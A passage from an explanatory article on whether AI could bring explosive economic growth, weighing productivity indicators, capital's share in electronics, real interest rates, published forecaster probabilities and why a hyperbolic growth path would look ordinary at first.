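| None | Growth in output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; two measures of how far machines make goods without human work |

Six of the twelve indicators are above 80% of the simulations, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But several of the six measure nearly the same thing, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence. The simulations also assume that each series stays level after 2010, so a trend that began long before modern AI can be rated strong just because it continued. Both of the strong ratings are for trends of this kind.

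The two measures in the last row of the table deserve more weight because they bear directly on whether machines can build machines. For each dollar customers spend on a product, the lab calculates how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers, including workers at every supplier. If all of it went to capital, the product would need no human work at any stage. For electronics, capital's share has been flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet that people are becoming less necessary for making computers.

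### What interest rates imply

Real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab credits Chow, Halperin and Mazlish with a formal version of this argument. A standard formula for it is

r = ρ + γ·g

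where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is how much people prefer having things now to having them later, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Investors don't know whether explosive growth will happen, so interest rates should reflect how likely they think it is. Suppose consumption will grow by 2% a year for five years, and then might grow by 30% a year for the next five. The table shows how much this possibility would add to the interest rate on a ten-year bond if γ is 1.

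| Chance of explosive growth | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50% | 4.3 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points |

A small chance of explosive growth has little effect because people value a bond mostly for the money it would pay if they did not become rich. Under these assumptions, a 10% chance would add at most about 1.1 points, however fast growth became.

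The lab uses the interest rates on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. In June it still rated them as neutral evidence, but by July it had changed the rating to mild, meaning that they were high but not clearly outside their historical range. This is evidence that investors do not think explosive growth within ten years is nearly certain. It does not show that they put the chance below 10%, and a ten-year bond gives almost no information about growth after the mid-2030s.

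Interest rates can also be misleading in both directions. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. If most of the gains went to a small number of shareholders, other savers would not expect to become much richer and would have no reason to save less. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Brown points out that strong growth and stubborn inflation could give the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, more room to raise them. Investors may also be wrong, and someone who bet on explosive growth years too early could run out of money before other investors came to agree.

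### What forecasters expect

Published probabilities differ widely, partly because they answer different questions.

| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Will world output grow by more than 30% a year by 2100? | More than 10% likely |
| Ajeya Cotra, a colleague whom Davidson cites | Will AI make world output grow by about 20% to 30% a year? | About 50% likely by 2050 and 80% by 2100 |
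| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Will widespread automation lead to explosive growth this century? | About 50% likely |
| Clancy, 2023 | If AI can do most or all human work, will growth be at least ten times the past century's average for a decade or more? | 10% to 20% likely |
| Besiroglu, 2023 | Same question as Clancy | 65% likely |
| Economists in a survey that Davidson cites | How fast will income per person grow, on average, up to 2100? | 2.1% a year |

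Clancy and Besiroglu assumed that AI could already do most human work, so their probabilities leave out the chance that it never will. Nobody asked the economists for a probability of explosive growth, so they gave none. Each thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would be below 5%, but an average that low doesn't rule out explosive growth late in the century. If income grew by 2% a year until 2090 and then by 30% a year for a decade, average growth from 2021 to 2100 would still be about 5%.

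Davidson thinks these economists would have put the chance well below 1%, judging by the shape of their forecasts. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. The economists rated their expertise on the subject at 6 out of 10. The survey is good evidence of what economists expected when they extended recent trends, but not of what they would say about AI that could do most work.

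In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on that work, about 14%. This gave a rise in TFP of no more than 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. That effect would be too small to see in the productivity figures, so the lack of much change in them is consistent with his estimate. But the calculation leaves out new discoveries and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which are the main reasons to expect explosive growth.

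Conversable Economist expects modest effects for a decade or two. This is compatible with Davidson's forecast, which would be right even if explosive growth began in the 2090s.

### Why an acceleration would look ordinary at first

Most of the change on a hyperbolic path comes at the end, so today's figures are a poor test of it. The next table shows two economies that both grow by 3% in 2026. In the first, B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate, and growth reaches 30% around 2080. In the second, B is about 2.1 and growth reaches 30% in 2040.

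| Year | Growth if it reaches 30% around 2080 | Growth if it reaches 30% in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2031 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| 2036 | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| 2040 | 3.9% | 30% |
| 2056 | 5.9% | Equation has already reached infinity |
| 2076 | 17% | Equation has already reached infinity |

On the slower path, growth at first rises by only about 0.05 percentage points a year, while quarterly growth in the United States has recently swung by four points within a year. If annual growth varied by about 1.5 points for unrelated reasons, economists would need about 25 years of data to be fairly sure that it was rising. Ordinary growth today is therefore almost as likely on this path as in a world where growth never speeds up. The acceleration would be even harder to detect in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, in which growth is still only about 2.5% in 2075.

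Current figures are somewhat stronger evidence against a very early explosion. On the path to 30% growth by 2040, growth reaches 4.4% in 2031 and 8.4% in 2036. A few good years could also produce the first figure, but the second is far above anything the world economy has sustained. These paths assume that growth speeds up smoothly. If AI took over the last essential tasks quite suddenly, growth could stay near 3% until shortly before it took off.
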